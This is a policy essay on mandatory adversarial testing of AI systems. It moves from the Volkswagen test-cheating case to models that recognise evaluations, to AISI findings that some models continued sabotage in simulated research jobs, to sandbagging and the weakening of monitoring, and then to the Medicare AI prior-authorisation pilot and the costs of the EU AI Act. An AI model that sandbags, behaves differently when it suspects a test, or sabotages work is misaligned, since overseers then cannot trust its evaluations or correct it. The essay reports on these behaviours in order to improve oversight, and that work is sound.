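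A product built to pass the test is harder to deal with. The car industry has two well-documented examples, one honest and one fraudulent.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, began crashing just the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, into a rigid barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. No law required a good result, but buyers read the ratings, and manufacturers redesigned dozens of models to do better.

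In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned the top rating. Only one would have earned the same rating there. In a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches (33 centimetres) further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the following year.

The test led manufacturers to protect drivers better in these cars, but the improvement was mostly limited to what was tested. Similarly, a chatbot company that knows a regulator will try 300 adversarial prompts in English could, without lying to anyone, train its model to resist those tricks in English but not in Finnish. A regulator can address this as IIHS did, by varying the test without warning.

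In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

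Some Volkswagens passed mandatory emissions tests but far exceeded the limit on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University discovered this by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in a laboratory. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the road tests weren't simply too harsh.

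A logistic regression like the Veterans Affairs risk score treats a test patient exactly like a real one, so it can't behave differently during a test, as those cars did, unless somebody programs it to. The problem is more serious for language models. A model trained on a large part of the internet has learned from a great deal of text about AI testing, and it may behave differently during a test even if nobody intended it to.

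### Models that recognise tests

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety lab Apollo Research showing that advanced models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some models also reason about how to respond strategically. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more safely during a test than in ordinary use.

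AISI found that models could sometimes underperform on tests when told to, but had seen no evidence that any model it had tested by late 2025 tried to do so spontaneously. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also tested how well the models could tell these simulations from real work, because a model that knew it was in a simulation might have had a reason to behave well.

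Recognition of tests has since become very common in at least one model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent cases and sees no bad behaviour. By the usual rough calculation, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 960 of those cases, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and the true rate in such cases could be as high as 7 percent. Even those 40 may be unusual, and a model can recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

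The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly in real use. Considering that it might be in a test is weaker than concluding that it is, and a model that reached that conclusion might act no differently. In an artificial scenario, the thought is also correct. It would help to know how often the model considers the same possibility during real work. If that rate were also 96 percent, the tests would be quite representative, because the model would be equally unsure in both settings. The tests would reveal much less if the rate were 2 percent.

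If a model may have recognised a test, a failed result loses far less of its value than a passed one. AISI examined whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, did so 7 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The 7 percent is a real warning even if Mythos Preview recognised some of the scenarios as tests, because it still continued the sabotage in some of the cases AISI saw. The zero for Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret, since the model may have refrained because it recognised the tests. AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

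Apollo Research (2026) predicts that the problem will get harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding what they have noticed. Testers can't safely assume that this prediction is wrong.

The same weakness could affect an ordinary robustness test. A small firm checking its benefits chatbot might write 500 letters from "Test Claimant, 1 Sample Street" and hide a crude instruction in each. The chatbot might ignore all of the instructions, partly because the letters look like a test, and then follow one in a genuine letter from a landlord. The firm could reduce this risk by adding the instructions to real letters, with names and account numbers changed, and mixing these in with ordinary work. A much higher failure rate than on the obviously fake letters would suggest that the first test was a poor guide to how the chatbot behaves in use.

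Developers can also monitor a system while people use it. Often, a second AI model reviews the system's actions and written reasoning, and stops it before it does harm. But AISI reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, so monitoring can't fully make up for weaker tests of the most advanced agents. Most systems in hospitals and benefits offices do simpler things, such as approve or refuse requests, and their operators can check the decisions directly.

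### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 it began a six-state pilot, Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), that requires this prior authorisation for 13 services, including some injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial.

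Much of what the public knows about the pilot comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare in March and published about 1,000 pages of its records in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. EFF opposes the way the government is using AI in the pilot, and its summaries stress the failures, but the contracts, status reports and letters are government records.

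Ohio is an unusually clear case of a deadline taking priority over testing. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling the state, warned Medicare that it would go live with software it had not finished or fully tested. It blamed changing requirements and a lack of time to test the whole process with doctors. Medicare kept the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

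This failure was fairly safe, since no patient loses treatment because of an automatic approval. But it meant that the system in use in Ohio would at first do none of the checking Medicare had hired the company to do. Any earlier test would have evaluated the planned software, which patients weren't yet dealing with.

Medicare's checks after the launch quickly found problems. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters Medicare sent to four of the six companies between January and March.

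| Company and state | Problem that Medicare raised | What is known about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days; the limit was three days | The company said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The company said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
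| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | The released records contain no written reply |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February | Medicare demanded a correction plan and threatened to withhold payment; some features were still unfinished or untested in April |

The Genzeon and Zyter cases went much as a regulator would hope. The agency measured each system in use and told the company what was wrong, and the company reported a repair. But only the companies have claimed success, and nobody has published before-and-after figures to confirm it. Both companies were also recovering from a rushed start, so some of the delays might have shrunk even without a letter from the agency.

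Nearly all of these problems concern delays and paperwork, which are easy to count. The delays can be serious: EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, and doctors described patients in tears from pain while they waited. In a survey cited by Hanson, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. The survey did not compare them with hospitals in a state outside the pilot, such as neighbouring Oregon, but a change that large is unlikely to be a coincidence.

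The records contain much less evidence about whether the denials were medically right. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Medicare chose these services because it believed that doctors overuse them, so a high denial rate might reflect either correct decisions or errors. EFF had asked for any tests of the companies' AI for accuracy, bias or invented facts. Its case page lists audit procedures and quality measures among the released documents but no results of such tests, although Medicare is still handing over records.

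Readers could easily infer too much from the approval rates in Texas, which the *Washington Post* published before EFF obtained any records. Cohere Health, the company there, approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent in the end. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) says the increase came after human review. These figures don't establish that doctors overruled the AI in 22 of every 38 cases it had not approved, or nearly three in five, because PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62 percent as approvals on first submission. Some of the other requests may only have lacked a document, in which case the AI may have made no mistake.

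The payment rules make it more important to find out. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay a claim, and they lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. Poor quality scores, which reflect timeliness and accuracy, cut a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF. If each denial earns $100, a careful company that denies 10,000 requests makes $1 million, while a careless one that denies 12,000 makes $1.08 million even after the full 10 percent penalty. The careless company would earn less only if it lost about 890 more appeals than the careful one, and many people who are old and in pain never appeal.

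The required human review is a safeguard, but reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may tend to agree with it. Medicare could measure this by hiding the recommendation for a random 1,000 requests. If reviewers denied 15 percent of those requests and 30 percent of the others, the AI would be changing their decisions. A panel of specialists could then check the disputed cases to see which group was right.

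Medicare would also have to examine approvals, which complaints and appeals never reveal. A clinic might discover that a particular phrase in its notes gets requests approved, and then use it for every patient. The clinic would have no reason to report this attack with altered inputs. An auditor could find it by comparing a random sample of approved requests with the patients' full records.

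## Should the baseline be mandatory?

Some vendors test their products against attacks and publish model cards voluntarily. The argument for a mandate is that the market gives the others little reason to. A hospital choosing between two risk scores can compare their prices and try them on old records, but it can't easily tell which one could be manipulated with a few false diagnosis codes. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) applies the economic idea of a "market for lemons" to products whose performance buyers can judge but whose security they can't. Buyers who can't recognise the safer product won't pay extra for it, so a vendor that spends €50,000 on attack tests can't recover the money by charging more than a rival that skips them.

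In theory, good vendors could solve this by publishing their results, because buyers would assume the worst about any vendor that stayed silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that this often fails because sellers disclose selectively or bury bad news in complicated detail, as they can with voluntary model cards.

The researchers also simulated such a market. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each one to an AI system from a pool of ten that included bad ones. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset the effect of doubling the number of bad systems. Other participants, who saw both figures in a market with many bad systems, avoided the bad ones but gave only about 58 percent of the work to systems that were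 right 90 percent of the time. Required disclosure can therefore help buyers, but more disclosure doesn't guarantee good decisions. The experiment did not cover robustness.

Better information for buyers doesn't help people who aren't buyers. A patient doesn't choose the hospital's risk score, and someone claiming housing benefit can't take the claim to an agency with a better chatbot. An employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant may lose little, because it has other applicants. This is the best argument for a mandate, since it would hold even if every buyer were perfectly informed. A European Commission official told Tech Monitor that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

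Smart home devices offer a rough comparison between a voluntary code and a law. In 2018 the UK government asked manufacturers to provide a public contact for reporting security flaws, and in April 2024 it made this compulsory. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many popular manufacturers worldwide have a policy for receiving such reports. The share rose from 9.7 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2023, about 3 points a year, and then to 35.6 percent in 2024 and 40.5 percent in 2025. The jump in 2024 suggests that the law helped, although the list of manufacturers changes every year and many don't sell in Britain. The comparison is also limited because publishing a contact page is far easier than testing an AI system against attacks.

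### What would it cost?

Estimates of the cost to one company range from a few thousand euros to €600,000, mostly because they count different things. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put compliance with the AI Act at up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, and checks at another 2 to 5 percent. Those figures come from a study led by the think tank CEPS, whose *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) separately prices a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its work. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to reach much higher totals. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, gives the highest figures for a single firm in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

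| Estimate by | Cost to one company | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €6,000–7,000 per system, plus €3,000–7,500 for any outside check | Extra work for a company that already follows normal practice |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system, for a company that has none |
| Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 | Apparently CEPS's highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance |
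| Bonefeld-Dahl | €320,000–600,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A 50-person firm whose AI counts as high-risk under product-safety law |

Bonefeld-Dahl's upper figure looks too high for an initial cost because, according to her references, it includes €300,000 in annual operating costs. The rest is €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

The Center for Data Innovation also calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the critics had applied its estimate of 17 percent extra cost to all AI spending. The estimate applied only to high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. CEPS is right, but the Commission's low figure has problems too. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission left out the cost of quality management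 because most companies making AI systems supposedly had it in place already. That is plausible for a maker of scanners but much less so for a ten-person startup selling hiring software. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft. It approved the second but found that the report still did "not clearly justify the presented cost levels".

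The total also depends on how many systems are high-risk. The Commission assumed 5 to 15 percent, while a startup survey by KI-Verband, the German AI association, put the share at 33 to 50 percent. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* also found a share well above the Commission's among 628 German startups. But it classified each startup by its riskiest use, so it may overstate the share of systems that are high-risk.

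We can learn little from these estimates about the cost of adversarial-robustness tests. The Commission left about €10,700 per system for accuracy and robustness out of its figure because it assumed companies do this work anyway. That assumption is reasonable for accuracy, because customers notice when a product doesn't work, but poor for resistance to attack, which customers can't see.

Better figures may not exist. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says there are "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, since most of the Act does not yet apply. It estimates from 44 survey responses that costs would be 34 percent higher without harmonised standards. The responses produce that figure only if the 40 percent of respondents who gave no number are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out gives about 57 percent.

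Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. A €330,000 management system costs a vendor €33,000 per hospital if it serves ten hospitals, and €330 if it serves 1,000. The Commission still chose not to exempt small firms, because software lets a small company affect millions of people. That is a good reason to keep the duty, but it should also be made cheaper for them. A vendor can test a risk score, write its model card and log its data without the full management system, which accounts for most of the disputed cost.

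### Paperwork, attackers and old tests

Another objection is that companies will produce documents instead of safer products. For *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and civil-society groups. They found broad support for the AI Act's aims but also complaints about redundant documentation.

Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose safety barriers kept stopping production at night because animals set them off. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned it after looking at the Act's requirements, which included bias evidence and penetration testing as well as paperwork. Some of that may have been excessive, but a machine could injure a kneeling worker whom the camera failed to recognise. A good mandate would require testing for that failure and drop documents that nobody uses.

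Publishing weaknesses could also help attackers. Software companies handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company typically has 30 to 90 days to fix it before anyone publishes it. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) points out that such policies don't require companies to reveal unfixed flaws.

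This works less well for AI, because retraining a model may reduce a weakness without removing it, so it might never be safe to publish the details. The vendor of a hospital score could instead publish that adding three false codes lifts 2 percent of patients over the cutoff, and tell only the regulator which codes. Hospitals would then know how serious the weakness is, while a dishonest clinic would learn little about how to exploit it.

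Companies can also build products to pass a fixed test, as Volkswagen did. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) cites reports that Fiat designed diesel engines to switch off their emission controls after 22 minutes of driving. Legislators can avoid writing into law a test that will become outdated by specifying the duty to test and the tester's budget and independence, and letting testers choose new attacks each time.

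Because hardening a model can lower its ordinary accuracy, a mandate could in principle harm more patients than it protects. That depends on how much damage an attack causes. The hardened scan reader in the earlier example made fewer mistakes than the unhardened one only if attackers altered more than about 9 percent of scans. If each successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, hardening reduces total harm once attackers alter more than about 1 percent.

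Probably few hospitals face even that many altered scans. But this is an objection to requiring a particular defence or a high robustness score, and a duty to test and report involves neither. A hospital that learns its scan reader is easy to fool can keep the more accurate model and accept scans only from clinics it trusts.

### The alternatives

Critics of a mandate usually propose some other way to make AI safer. Each would catch failures that a test or a card misses.

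| Alternative | What it could catch that a test or card would miss | What a test or card could catch that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | A failure nobody thought to test for, once it injures someone who can prove the cause | A weakness that hasn't hurt anyone yet, or that hurts people who never learn AI was involved |
| Purchasing conditions | Poor performance on the buyer's own records | Flaws in products sold to buyers with little expertise or bargaining power |
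| Voluntary standards | New kinds of attack, if industry updates its standards faster than legislators change laws | Flaws at companies that ignore the standard |
| Approval before use | A product that did badly in an honest test but that the vendor wants to sell anyway | Susceptibility to attack, if the approving body checks only that the product resembles an older one |
| Monitoring after deployment | A gradual decline as patients or equipment change | A rare attack that produces a normal-looking result |

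Liability and testing support each other, because a patient who sues needs evidence, which a dated test report may supply. In its first opinion on the AI Act, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to explain the respective roles of regulation and liability. The Commission left liability to separate rules, which it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. Liability alone is particularly weak for rights-critical uses, where a rejected job applicant may never find out why.

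Purchasing conditions suit large buyers. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, Michael Craige argues that repealing the US model-card requirement for hospital software leaves each hospital to investigate every tool for itself. He would keep the cards, make them readable by software and combine them with continuous monitoring.

Britain chose a voluntary standard. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80 percent of those who answered supported its plan for a voluntary code that would become a global standard, later the ETSI baseline. That isn't the same as preferring a voluntary code to a law, because the question didn't offer the choice, and some of the 11 percent who disagreed did so because they wanted binding rules at once. Professional and industry bodies were divided:

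- ACCA, which represents accountants, supported the code and argued that companies working with AI are best placed to manage risks that change so quickly.
- techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new code at all.
- BCS (2024), the professional body for computing, wanted mandatory reporting of breaches and risks, partly to create a level playing field.

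Bonefeld-Dahl favours existing approval laws for machines and medical devices, which she calls the strictest in the world, and sees no evidence of harm that would justify another layer of rules. Legislators partly agreed when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. But regulators would rarely have a record of an attack on a model even if one had happened, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that attacks have caused none.

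In the Commission's consultation, businesses asked for more flexibility in how they monitor high-risk systems after sale. Flexibility makes sense for ordinary errors, since a hospital scoring system and a lift controller fail in different ways.

### Where supporters of a mandate disagree

Supporters of a mandate disagree about how much it should cover. In the consultation before the AI Act, industry and public authorities wanted binding rules only for high-risk uses, while citizens and civil-society groups were more likely to want broader ones. In 2025, consumer groups and some standards bodies opposed even a delay to the high-risk rules, because it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

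They also disagree about who should test. A vendor knows its system best but has little reason to look hard for flaws. Independent testers are more credible but may be scarce. Respondents told DSIT that the market might lack the skills to carry out its code. EAIF (2025), which represents European AI startups, wants firms that complete a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by a regulator, to count as compliant. This could work well for small firms if the trial included an attack by a tester who would not benefit from a pass.

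Arguments over who sees the results can be heated even when little money is at stake. EAIF wanted to end public registration of systems that providers had judged exempt from the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed doing so. The Commission estimated that this would save €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU. The final law kept the public entries but removed their most useful part, the providers' reasons, for very little gain.

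Someone must have the authority to set pass marks. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, report that the European standards bodies are reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. The consumer group ANEC and the digital-rights group EDRi agree that such decisions should stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission set thresholds for each use. For example, a consistent 20 percent gap between groups' scores in a job evaluation could trigger an investigation, while the threshold for access to medical care could be much lower.

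EU rules for tests that diagnose HIV or COVID-19 already specify how many experiments must be run, who runs them and what score a product must reach. No single pass mark could cover every kind of AI, but a regulator could write equally precise rules for hospital risk scores.

In comments to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that if a small difference in classification greatly changes the regulatory burden, manufacturers will design devices to get a lighter classification rather than to reduce risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it wants the FDA to write standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. The first proposal is sound, but the second needs a safeguard because companies that help choose the test also have an interest in passing it.

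A mandate must also specify when to test again. An annual retest is easy to enforce but may come eleven months after a harmful update. Retesting after every change would catch that update but could overwhelm a company like the one Bonefeld-Dahl describes, a carmaker whose employees create 300 small AI apps a week. Neither rule covers a system that stays the same while attackers improve. A regulator could require vendors to rerun an automated set of attacks after every update, and to commission a full test when they retrain the model, put it to a new use, or learn of a published attack that works on similar systems.
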